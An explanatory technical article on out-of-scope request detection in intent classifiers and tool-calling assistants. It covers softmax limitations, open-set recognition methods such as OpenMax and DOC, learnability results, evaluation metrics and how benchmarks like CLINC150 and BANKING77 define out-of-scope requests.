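# Open-set intent classification and the detection of out-of-scope user requests

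## Intents, scope and the forced choice of a closed classifier

A task-oriented dialogue system is software that lets people do specific tasks, such as checking a bank balance, moving a hotel booking or blocking a stolen card, by typing or speaking to it. Its developers list these tasks in advance. Each entry on the list is an intent, the action or answer a user wants, and each message or spoken turn from the user is an utterance. Intent classification assigns each utterance to one of these intents. Development toolkits such as Google's Dialogflow and Amazon's Lex first have developers collect example utterances for every intent.

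Users of a system with a fixed list of intents rarely know what is on the list. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, concluded that every such system will therefore receive out-of-scope (OOS) requests, which a user may reasonably make but which match none of the supported intents. Other papers call these requests out-of-domain, out-of-distribution, open or unknown. The supported intents are the known intents, and an utterance that matches one of them is in scope. A closed-set classifier can choose only among known intents, while an open-set classifier can also choose "none of these".

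Larson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a personal-finance assistant. The user asks for an account balance and gets it. The user then asks for something the assistant does not support, but the classifier assigns the request to a known intent, so the reply is irrelevant. When the user makes another unsupported request, the classifier labels it out of scope, and the assistant gives a fallback, the reply it keeps for requests it cannot match.

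### From utterance to action

A conventional intent classifier starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns the utterance into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, used BERT and four related language models as encoders, each of which produces a vector *h* of 768 numbers. A final layer multiplies *h* by a matrix of learned weights *W* and adds a vector *b*, which gives one score, or logit, for each of the *K* known intents:

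$$z = Wh + b$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The system picks the intent with the highest probability and runs whatever code the developers wrote for it.

Suppose a bank assistant has three known intents, and a user asks it "will it rain in Leeds tomorrow". The final layer might produce the scores below, which are invented for illustration.

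| Known intent | Score *z* | *e* to the power *z* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.60 |
| Transfer money | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Report lost card | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Sum | | 4.55 | 1.00 |

The assistant reads out the user's balance. The denominator includes only the three known intents, so their probabilities sum to 1.00 whatever the user typed. The 0.60 is the classifier's estimate of how likely the utterance is to be a balance request, assuming it expresses one of those three intents. With three intents, the top probability can never fall below one third, even for gibberish.

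Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which might have helped show that an utterance fits none of the intents. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from all three scores, as if the utterance fit every intent very badly, leaves the probabilities unchanged because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. If "how do I balance on a surfboard" received scores of 4, 1 and 0, perhaps because it shares a word with the training examples for the balance intent, the top probability would be 0.94.

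Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and compute the scores from their final state. On a balanced dataset, the final states for each intent formed a distinct cluster, lined up with the row of *W* that scores that intent. But the formula scores every point in the space, including regions far from any training sentence. Researchers on open-set recognition call the danger of labelling those regions "open space risk".

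An obvious fix is to add a class for everything else. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the task this way, with labels 1 to *K* in the training data and 1 to *K*+1 in the test data, where the extra label covers all novel categories. This is hard because the extra class usually has no training examples, and its members have nothing in common except their absence from the list of known classes. Many systems therefore keep the *K*-way classifier and reject an utterance when its top probability falls below a threshold, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments.

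A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describe the task, list the possible intents, define an out-of-scope (OOS) label, give the preceding utterances and the output format, and end with the utterance to classify. The model outputs either an intent or the OOS label, so there is no separate rejection step.

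In a tool-calling agent, the list of intents becomes a list of tools, which are functions that the surrounding application runs when the model calls them. Each tool has a name, a description and parameters. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application sends the model a request along with the available tools, and the model returns a call, such as a weather function with "Paris" as its argument. The application runs the code and sends back the output, and the model then answers the user or makes more calls. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) used tool calling only to classify requests. They presented each intent as a tool, added one named "fallback", and required the model to call a tool. In one prompt, they listed tools for cancelling a credit card, paying a bill and reporting a lost card, and instructed the model to assign "I want to cancel my account" to the fallback.

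Here "none of these" is an option only because the developers wrote it down. OpenAI's default setting lets the model call no tool, while "required" makes it call at least one. A developer who chooses "required" without providing a fallback tool recreates the closed classifier. Even when a model can decline, it may not do so. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) both document models that call an unsuitable tool when they should decline.

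Language models have not replaced the older classifiers, partly because of cost. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) kept the intent classifier of a commercial system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day, and sent an utterance to a language model only when the classifier's prediction was uncertain.

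### Scope is a fact about the system

Larson and colleagues' OOS examples include "create a contact labeled mom", which is OOS because none of the 150 intents in their dataset covers it. A phone assistant could easily carry it out. The sentence alone doesn't determine whether it is OOS, and it would become in-scope if a developer added the missing intent. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues give an example from public administration, where a citizen asks the wrong office to renew a document. The request reads exactly like a legitimate one, so a detector that checked only for strange wording would miss it.

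Developers usually define the scope of a language-model assistant in its system prompt, the instructions they place before the conversation. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 such assistants. Each system prompt specifies a role and the allowed and forbidden behaviours, and so divides all possible queries into those inside the assistant's domain and those outside it.

A prompt sets a looser boundary than a list of intents, though. A request that matches nothing on the list is OOS by definition. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict it to their core use case, but does not treat every request the prompt leaves unmentioned as out of scope. If the prompt sets Claude up as customer service for a software product and a user asks a general coding question,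 Claude can typically help, because the business would probably want it to. Two careful people could label that request differently. Lei and colleagues handled this difficulty in their test data by keeping an in-domain question only when all three annotators agreed that it was in-domain.

### Requests that resemble OOS requests

Some requests are difficult for an assistant for reasons other than being out of scope, and they need a different response. "Sort out my savings" is ambiguous for the three-intent bank assistant because the user may want the balance or a transfer, and the assistant can find out which by asking. STAR, a collection of multi-turn dialogues, has separate "ambiguous" and "out_of_scope" labels, but Lang and colleagues count the utterances under both as OOS samples. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tool-using agents refrain from acting when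 they should. It divides the cases more finely, with separate categories for an ambiguous action, a missing parameter (such as a transfer with no payee) and insufficient tools. Only the last category corresponds to an OOS request.

"How much dosh have I got left" is in scope because it asks for the balance, though the training examples may never have used those words. Sali and Toraman call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of intents stays the same, and contrast it with semantic shift, where the intent itself is new. An OOS detector should flag semantic shift and ignore covariate shift. This is hard for any method that relies on measuring unfamiliarity, since both kinds of utterance are unfamiliar.

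Refusing a request on safety grounds is different from rejecting it as out of scope. "Move my mother's savings to my account before she notices" matches the transfer intent very well, but a bank would want its assistant to refuse it. A question about the weather is harmless but outside the bank's scope. Anthropic's document distinguishes these two kinds of limit. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss current weather conditions, Claude should comply on the assumption that the airline has a business reason, perhaps that customers would take the answer as advice about delays. There are other requests that Claude should refuse whatever reason a business gives.

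An OOS request is near if it falls in the same subject area as the known intents, and far if it falls in an unrelated one. Zhang and colleagues call these "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" OOS. In their banking example, a request for a banking service the system does not offer is near, and a request for an online TV show is far. For the three-intent assistant, "what rate do you pay on savings" is near and a question about the rain in Leeds is far. The labels depend on the list of intents, just as scope does, and no sharp line divides them. For example, a question to a bank about travel insurance could be either.

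### Counting the errors

A detector makes a false acceptance when it treats an OOS request as a known intent, and a false rejection when it treats an in-scope request as OOS. Larson and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a false rejection triggers a fallback that prompts the user to try again or explains what the system covers. This ranking is sensible for an assistant that mostly answers questions, but it is less obviously right when a customer with a stolen card gives up after the second fallback.

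The standard measures are easiest to follow on one set of invented results, for 1,000 requests.

| | Accepted as a known intent | Rejected as OOS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| OOS | 50 | 150 | 200 |

OOS recall is the share of OOS requests that the system rejects: 150 of 200, or 75%. OOS precision is the share of rejections that were right: 150 of 190, or 79%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

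$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 77% here. In-scope accuracy is a separate figure, and it needs a fact that the table leaves out, namely how many of the 760 accepted requests reached the correct intent. If 720 did, accuracy is 720 of 800, or 90%. Zhang and colleagues count a rejected in-scope request as wrong in this figure, so false rejections lower it too.

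Precision depends heavily on the share of OOS requests in the traffic. If the same detector receives 800 in-scope requests and only 20 OOS ones, it will catch 15 of the 20 but still reject 40 in-scope requests. Recall stays at 75%, but precision drops to 27%. A precision figure from a test set therefore means little without the share of OOS requests in that set.

Macro F1 can also hide poor OOS detection. It is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so in a system with 150 intents and one OOS class, a 30-point drop in OOS F1 would lower the average by only 0.2 points. For this reason, many papers report in-scope and OOS results separately. Sali and Toraman did so on a banking dataset with half of its intents held out as OOS. Their conventional classifier with a rejection threshold reached an in-scope F1 of 92.7% but rejected only 42.5% of the OOS requests.

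All these figures are measured at one setting of the detector. Most detectors produce an OOS score and reject whatever scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects fewer in-scope requests but accepts more OOS ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOS request scores higher than a randomly chosen in-scope one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Lang and colleagues recommend AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, when one kind of request far outnumbers the other.

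FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. If OOS requests are the positive class, it is the share of in-scope requests that the system rejects when it catches 95% of OOS requests. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which concerns shifted images, follows this convention. Much of the work on text reverses it. Lang and colleagues treat in-scope samples as positive, as does *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (2022), so FPR@95 is the share of OOS requests that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of in-scope ones.

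FPR@95 can differ widely depending on which class is treated as positive, as these invented results show. The system in the table accepts 760 of 800 in-scope requests (95%) and 50 of 200 OOS requests, so its FPR@95 is 25% with in-scope requests as positive. To catch 190 of the 200 OOS requests (95%), it would have to reject more readily and might turn away 320 in-scope requests, which would make its FPR@95 40% with OOS requests as positive. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, but readers comparing FPR@95 across papers have to check which class each paper treats as positive.

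A classifier can also have a high AUROC but a poor FPR@95. In the 2022 experiments on text, a baseline BERT classifier was trained on half of the intents in CLINC150, the dataset of Larson and colleagues, and requests from the other half were treated as OOS. Its AUROC was 92.1%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope requests, it also accepted 39% of the OOS ones.

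## Open-set recognition theory and its transfer from images to text

Many methods for detecting OOS requests come from image recognition, where the counterpart of an OOS request is a picture of something outside the training classes. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. One of their examples is an application for biologists interested in a single species of fish. The developers can collect pictures of that species and of some other things, but the classifier may later receive pictures of any object found in the same settings.

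### Open space risk

A classifier's empirical risk is its error on the training data, and ordinary training aims to keep that low. Scheirer and colleagues added a term for "open space", the part of the feature space far from any known example, where the data give no good reason to prefer one label to another. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 where the classifier accepts *x* as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let *S* be a ball large enough to hold all the positive training examples together with *O*, the open space that the classifier accepts. The open space risk is then a ratio of volumes:

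$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

Of all the space that the classifier accepts, this is the share that lies far from the data. Open-set recognition means finding the function that minimizes a weighted sum,

$$\arg\min_{f} \left\{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \right\}$$

where *R<sub>E</sub>* is the empirical risk and the constant *λ<sub>r</sub>* sets its weight. The two terms conflict because *f* has to come from a family of fairly simple functions. Shrinking the accepted region eventually cuts off training examples, and stretching it to take them all in also takes in open space. Without that restriction, a classifier could do perfectly on both terms by memorizing its training examples, and it would be useless.

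Linear classifiers do very badly on the new term. Such a classifier accepts *x* whenever *w*·*x* + *b* is positive, which means everything on one side of a plane. Moving a distance *t* from an accepted point in the direction of *w* raises the score by *t* times the length of *w*, so the classifier also accepts every point along the way, however far from the data. Scheirer and colleagues put the training data in a ball of radius *r* inside a larger ball of radius *R*, and counted the shell between them as open space. In *d* dimensions the risk is roughly

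$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^d$$

which approaches 1 as *R* grows. With the 768-number embeddings of a BERT encoder, it is already above 0.999 when the outer ball is only 1% wider than the inner one.

A softmax classifier has the same fault, and its confidence can increase with the distance. The bank assistant assigned a probability of 0.60 to the question about rain in Leeds being a balance request. If the constants *b* are zero, multiplying the question's embedding by ten also multiplies the scores by ten, which raises the probability to 0.9997.

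Scheirer and colleagues' remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only points in the slab between them. As the outer ball grows, the fraction of it that the slab fills falls to zero, and so does the risk by their measure. But the slab still extends without limit parallel to the planes, so the machine can have zero measured risk and still accept points at any distance from the data.

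### OpenMax

The definition also does not specify the space in which to measure distance. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, used the space of class scores that a deep network produces just before the softmax. They call the scores for one image its activation vector. A picture of a hammerhead shark produces high scores for other sharks and large fish too, and low scores for baseballs. An image from an unknown class may score highest on "hammerhead" without matching the rest of that pattern. Softmax thresholding makes little use of this mismatch because it uses only the top probability.

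Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For each class, it computes the mean activation vector of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then measures each of those images' distance from the mean and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in their experiments). The fitted curve *F* converts a new input's distance from the mean into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

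When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top *α* of them. The class at rank *i*, with score *v<sub>i</sub>* and distance *d<sub>i</sub>*, gets the weight

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

and its score becomes *ω<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*. (The algorithm as printed has 1 − *F* in place of *F*, which would penalize inputs for being close to the mean. The paper's prose describes the version above.) Everything that the known classes lose goes to a new "unknown" class:

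$$\hat{v}_0 = \sum_i v_i\,(1 - \omega_i)$$

A softmax over all the revised scores, including the new "unknown" score, gives the final probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

To see the effect on the surfboard question from the previous section, suppose *α* is 3 and the question's activation vector lies far from the means of the two leading intents, so that *F* is 0.9 for both.

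| | Original score | Softmax probability | Revised score | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance | 4.0 | 0.94 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Transfer money | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Report lost card | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Unknown | | | 2.7 | 0.65 |

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image network with 1,000 classes. They mixed 50,000 ordinary test images with 15,000 images from other categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people can't recognize but a network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly (about 4%) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. It does especially well on fooling images, but a bank assistant will rarely receive requests equivalent to those.

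Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk in the space of activation vectors. The guarantee doesn't cover an unknown input whose activation vector lies close to a known class. They give the example of an unfamiliar kind of shark, whose vector may not differ enough for OpenMax to reject it. So they kept the threshold on the top probability.

### From pictures to documents

Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, applied the idea of open space risk to text classification. They objected that the 1-vs-set machine's slab is infinite, so they enclosed each class in a ball instead. Their method finds the centre of a class's training documents and describes every document by ten measures of its similarity to that centre. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, then uses only these ten numbers to separate the class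 from the other known classes. A cut-off on similarity to a centre corresponds to a sphere in the original space, so the accepted region is finite. The method labels a document outside every ball as unknown. They note that each class should ideally be a Gaussian cloud of equal width in all directions.

Fei and Liu tested their method on Amazon reviews of 50 product types and posts from 20 internet newsgroups, leaving some classes out of training but including them in testing. The method had the best macro F1 in 23 of 28 settings. When trained on 25 of the 50 product types, it scored 61.5%, against 53.3% for the same kind of classifier without the balls.

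The method did poorly when the known classes were few and far apart. With only 2 of 10 newsgroups known, it scored 41.7%, while the 1-vs-set machine scored 67.8%. Fei and Liu traced this to the radius, which the method sets by the distance to the other known classes. When they trained on a newsgroup about the X Window System and one about cars, the classifier rejected 16% of the unknown posts. When they replaced cars with a newsgroup about Microsoft Windows, it rejected 51%. A small assistant with three unrelated intents would have the same problem as the first pair, because its training data would not force the boundaries to be tight.

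*DOC* (deep open classification; Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) instead changes the output layer of a neural network. Each known class gets its own sigmoid, a function that turns one score *z* into a probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) without reference to the other scores. For each sigmoid, training treats examples of its class as positive and all other known examples as negative. The resulting probabilities depend on the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. Subtracting 10 from all three of the bank assistant's scores would push every sigmoid below 0.001.

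DOC rejects a document when every class's probability is below that class's threshold. To set the threshold, it takes the probabilities *p* that the network gives a class's own training examples and adds a mirror image of each on the other side of 1, at 2 − *p*. It treats the combined set as a Gaussian with mean 1, estimates the standard deviation *σ*, and sets

$$t = \max(0.5,\; 1 - 3\sigma)$$

A class whose examples all score close to 1, with a *σ* of 0.02, gets a threshold of 0.94, while a more scattered class with a *σ* of 0.2 gets the minimum of 0.5. The method needs no OOS examples, whereas Bendale and Boult used a sample of unknown images to tune OpenMax.

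With 5 of the 20 newsgroups known, DOC reached a macro F1 of 82.3%, against 59.3% for Fei and Liu's method and 35.7% for OpenMax. Most of its lead came from the sigmoids, since a fixed threshold of 0.5 already gave 75.9%. With 15 newsgroups known, the fixed threshold did slightly better than the fitted one. These results don't show that bounding the accepted region improves performance, because DOC doesn't bound it. A threshold on a sigmoid is a threshold on a linear score, so the region DOC accepts for each class is still unbounded in the space of the network's last hidden layer. Fitting the thresholds only moves the planes at the edges of these regions closer to the data.

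Documents are much longer than the requests people type to an assistant. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, compared the methods on short texts, using the same BERT encoder for each. They used three datasets, which were CLINC150; BANKING, with banking queries in 77 intents; and StackOverflow, with technical question titles in 20 classes. They kept a share of the classes as known and treated the rest as OOS. The table gives the F1 on the OOS class, in per cent.

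| Dataset and share of classes known | Softmax, threshold 0.5 | DOC | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 25% | 50.9 | 82.0 | 75.8 |
| BANKING, 25% | 41.4 | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| BANKING, 75% | 39.2 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| StackOverflow, 75% | 34.0 | 16.8 | 44.9 |

OpenMax does much better in Zhang, Xu and Lin's experiments than in the DOC experiments, even though they left its settings at their defaults because they lacked OOS examples. DOC is clearly ahead on CLINC150 but falls behind plain softmax on StackOverflow. Both methods can be transferred from one kind of data to another, but their ranking changes with the data.

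### Why rejection needs an assumption

Suppose two banks train assistants on the same example utterances for "check balance", but only one intends it to cover pending payments. A customer asks "what's about to leave my account", which no example resembles. A detector that learns only from the examples must treat the request the same way at both banks, so it is wrong at one. Adding more examples helps only if they show whether the intent covers pending payments.

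In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this kind of difficulty. Their learner is trained only on known data, then tested on a mixture of known and unknown data in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable over a set of possible situations if there is one algorithm whose error approaches the lowest achievable error in all of them as its training data grow. Detection is not learnable over the set of every possible situation, because in some of them the same input can come from either the known or the unknown data.

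Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings a family can produce) if some classifier in the family accepts infinitely many inputs and any single input can be rejected. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough to guarantee learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result by dropping the limit on the family of classifiers and allowing the number of examples needed to vary from case to case. They also showed that if a share *α* of the traffic is OOS, no method can guarantee an error rate below *α*(1 − *α*). With 20% OOS traffic, that bound is 16%, while a system that accepts every request has an error rate of 20%.

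Both papers also prove that detection is possible under certain conditions. One of Fang and colleagues' results requires a finite number of possible inputs. Text of limited length technically meets this condition, and a learner could accept exactly the sentences it has already seen, but the number of possible sentences is too large for this to be practical. CLINC150 has a vocabulary of 8,376 words and an average length of about eight, which allows more than 10<sup>31</sup> eight-word sequences. Another result assumes a finite number of possible sources of known data. In that case, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each source, a single classifier must come close to the lowest achievable error on both the known data and every kind of unknown data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues concluded that no detector will work everywhere and that different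 settings need different algorithms.

Garov and Chaudhuri's most usable condition is a gap of known width *τ* between the known and unknown inputs. A learner can then draw a ball of radius *τ* around each training example and accept whatever falls inside one. No unknown input can fall inside a ball, and with enough examples the balls cover nearly all the known data. Fei and Liu's method is similar, but its radius comes from the distance between known classes instead of from an assumption about the unknown inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties. They also found conditions that work without a fixed gap, such as limits on how abruptly the density of the data can change.

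Unlike the learner in these theorems, a deployed assistant has a log of real requests, but unlabelled requests don't remove the need for an assumption. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their threshold using recent unlabelled data. If two situations would produce the same unlabelled data but require different thresholds, any such detector behaves identically in both, so an assumption is needed to distinguish them. Reducing each input to one score adds a further limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that when a score gives many different inputs the same value, different input distributions can produce exactly the same score distribution.

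### Closed-set accuracy and rejection

These theorems concern the worst case. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that, on standard image benchmarks, rejection improves along with ordinary accuracy. They trained three methods, including a plain classifier that rejects inputs when its top softmax probability is low, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for separating known from unknown. They then trained the plain classifier for longer, with better data augmentation, and replaced the top probability with the top raw score. This version beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks, though it had no component designed for unknown classes.

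Their explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, its predictions at 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. More accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a better sign that something is wrong. However, calibration concerns only inputs that belong to the known classes, so a well-calibrated classifier can still be confident about unknown inputs. The explanation therefore also assumes that the classifier gives unknown inputs low confidence. Vaze and colleagues' results are evidence that this holds for the classes they held out, which is compatible with Fang and colleagues' proof that it cannot hold for all possible classes.

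The correlation was weaker on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, across networks of different designs. It was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pre-training had included some of the "unknown" categories. The pre-training text of language encoders usually includes out-of-scope topics too, such as the weather for a banking assistant.

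Later tests on images narrowed the claim. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found the correlation again in classifiers that match images to class names, but no clear correlation in systems that locate objects in images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covered 56 versions of one network and 21 detection methods, and found that average detection performance rises with accuracy and then falls. The pattern also varies between detection methods, depending on how the network was trained.

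Zhang, Xu and Lin's results bear on the same question for intents. With 75% of BANKING's intents known, softmax, DOC and OpenMax had almost the same F1 on the known intents, between 83.9% and 84.6%, but their F1 on OOS requests ranged from 39.2% to 50.9%. Zhang, Xu and Lin's own method, which learns a radius for each intent, reached 66.5% on OOS requests with only a slightly higher score on the known intents. Some of that spread may come from the choice of threshold. AUROC does not depend on that choice, but a deployed assistant needs a threshold as well as a good classifier.

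### How far the analogy holds

Whether an image or a request counts as unknown depends on which classes someone chose to list. The biologists chose their species of fish, and that choice made every other fish a negative example. Bendale and Boult took their unknown images from 360 categories that were in ImageNet's 2010 competition but not in its 2012 one. Dropping those categories made their images unknown, just as a developer who deletes an intent makes the requests it covered OOS. Vaze and colleagues complained that the usual image benchmarks don't define what a "visual class" is, and proposed collections of birds, cars and aircraft, where the classes have clear definitions.

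Species and intents differ more strongly in what determines the boundary of a class. Once the biologists have picked a species, biology largely determines whether a given fish belongs to it, and members of the species tend to look alike. The boundary of an intent depends on what its developers decided their code should handle. In the example of the two banks, the right answer differs even though the sentence, the customer's meaning and the training data are the same.

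An image classifier can aim to ignore all sufficiently small changes to its input, but an intent classifier has to ignore some and act on others of the same size. Bendale and Boult describe a picture of a hammerhead shark that a network labels "scuba diver" after nearly invisible changes to its pixels, although it still shows a shark. In text, changing one word in "I want to cancel my card" can change the correct label, because Sali and Toraman's banking prompt sends "I want to cancel my account" to the fallback. Replacing "money" with "dosh" is also a one-word change, but it should make no difference.

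This makes it harder to count on the gap that Garov and Chaudhuri's learner needs. Any gap between "card" and "account" has to come from the encoder, and training on the known intents does little to create one if none of them involves closing an account. Scheirer and colleagues also assumed that an input is positive or negative but never both, which doesn't hold for a request such as "What's my balance, and will it rain tomorrow?"

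The image methods should therefore transfer best to far OOS requests such as the question about rain, where an encoder can plausibly provide the gap. Fang and colleagues likewise expect detection to be learnable for images when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. For near OOS requests, the methods lack the developers' decision about where an intent ends, so the developers have to supply it, for example by labelling unsupported requests or writing down what each intent excludes.

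## How benchmarks decide what counts as out of scope

Benchmark builders often have no working assistant whose code determines which requests are out of scope, so they have to find out-of-scope requests another way. Some have paid people to write them. Others have left some of a dataset's intents out of the classifier's training data, borrowed sentences from a second dataset, or collected messages that users sent to live chatbots. These sources produce different kinds of unfamiliar requests, and a detector that does well on one kind can do badly on another.

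### Requests written to be out of scope

In 2019, Larson and colleagues compared seven existing collections of short queries and found that none offered a feasible way to measure performance on out-of-scope queries. Their own dataset, CLINC150, has 1,200 out-of-scope queries and 22,500 in-scope queries, with 150 for each of 150 intents in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. To build the dataset, the researchers first asked crowd workers to write questions and commands on a topic as they would to an artificial assistant. They grouped the results into intents by hand, then had workers write more queries for each intent.

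Some of the OOS queries were mistakes, in which a worker tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that matched none of them. The rest came from prompts on topics that the team found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt to keep them varied. Only about 69% of the queries from these prompts were OOS. With a list of intents this long, people trying to write an unsupported request often wrote a supported one, and only someone who knew the whole list could catch the error.

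The resulting OOS queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "what's the extended zipcode for my address", read like the in-scope ones and often share their topics. They test whether a detector can reject miscellaneous requests from people who only partly understand what an assistant does.

Larson and colleagues tried three ways of rejecting out-of-scope (OOS) queries. In *oos-train*, the classifier learns a 151st class from OOS examples. In *oos-threshold*, the system rejects a query when the top probability is too low. In *oos-binary*, one classifier decides whether a query is in scope and a second one picks the intent. The standard dataset has 100 OOS training examples, and an enlarged version has 250. To balance the classes for *oos-binary*, they either cut the in-scope examples to 1,000 or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the OOS examples.

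| Method and classifier | OOS training queries | In-scope accuracy (%) | OOS recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *oos-train*, BERT | 100 | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| *oos-train*, BERT | 250 | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| *oos-train*, Rasa | 250 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| *oos-threshold*, BERT | 0 | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| *oos-binary*, BERT, fewer in-scope examples | 250 | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| *oos-binary*, BERT, Wikipedia added | 250 | 96.0 | 40.4 |

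Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants, achieved the highest recall in any of the experiments, at 66.0%. Google's Dialogflow rejected only 14.0% of OOS queries when it learned the extra class from 100 examples. The proportion of OOS examples mattered as well as their number. When the team halved the in-scope training data and kept the same 100 OOS examples, Rasa's recall under *oos-train* rose from 45.3% to 55.0%.

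The threshold results probably understate what BERT could do. The team chose the threshold with the best validation score across all intents, counting OOS as one of them. But only 100 of the 3,100 validation queries are OOS (3%), compared with 1,000 of the 5,500 test queries (18%). If the score counted every query equally, this procedure favoured thresholds that accept too many test queries as in-scope. The procedure was also unstable, with Rasa's recall under *oos-threshold* falling from 31.2% to 1.0% when the in-scope training data was halved.

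Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, also had people write OOS requests, but showed them five examples of each known intent and let them scroll through more. The writers had to produce sensible English sentences that fit none of these intents. Two new annotators then checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The resulting dataset, ROSTD, adds about 4,590 OOS sentences to an existing collection of requests about matters such as alarms and the weather.

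About a third of the ROSTD sentences are underspecified questions, and 28% are subjective ones such as "What color goes well with navy blue?". Another 21% ask for actions far beyond the assistant, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Writers who can see the list of intents and are told to avoid it will tend to stay away from requests that resemble those intents too. ROSTD therefore probably has too few near OOS requests, since users who have never seen the list have no reason to avoid them.

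### Hiding known intents

Most intent datasets contain no out-of-scope requests. Researchers can still test rejection on them, as Zhang, Xu and Lin did, by keeping 25, 50 or 75% of the intents as known and hiding the rest until testing. This method requires no new data, and because the same people wrote the known and hidden requests under the same conditions, a model can't use differences in style to tell them apart.

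BANKING77, the banking dataset in those experiments, is a common choice. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) because datasets that cover many domains may miss the full complexity of any one domain. It has 13,083 customer-service queries in finely divided intents. One intent covers top-ups that failed and another covers top-ups that the bank reversed. If the protocol keeps the first and hides the second, a detector must accept "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" and reject a complaint that a finished top-up has vanished. Hiding intents in BANKING77 therefore mostly tests whether a detector can reject near OOS requests, while in CLINC150 the hidden intents may belong to a different domain from the known ones.

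Hidden intents are also tidier than real OOS traffic. Larson and colleagues objected that hidden intents come from a small set of coherent classes. These classes cover only requests that some developer once thought worth supporting, so they leave out remarks, half-finished questions and one-off demands.

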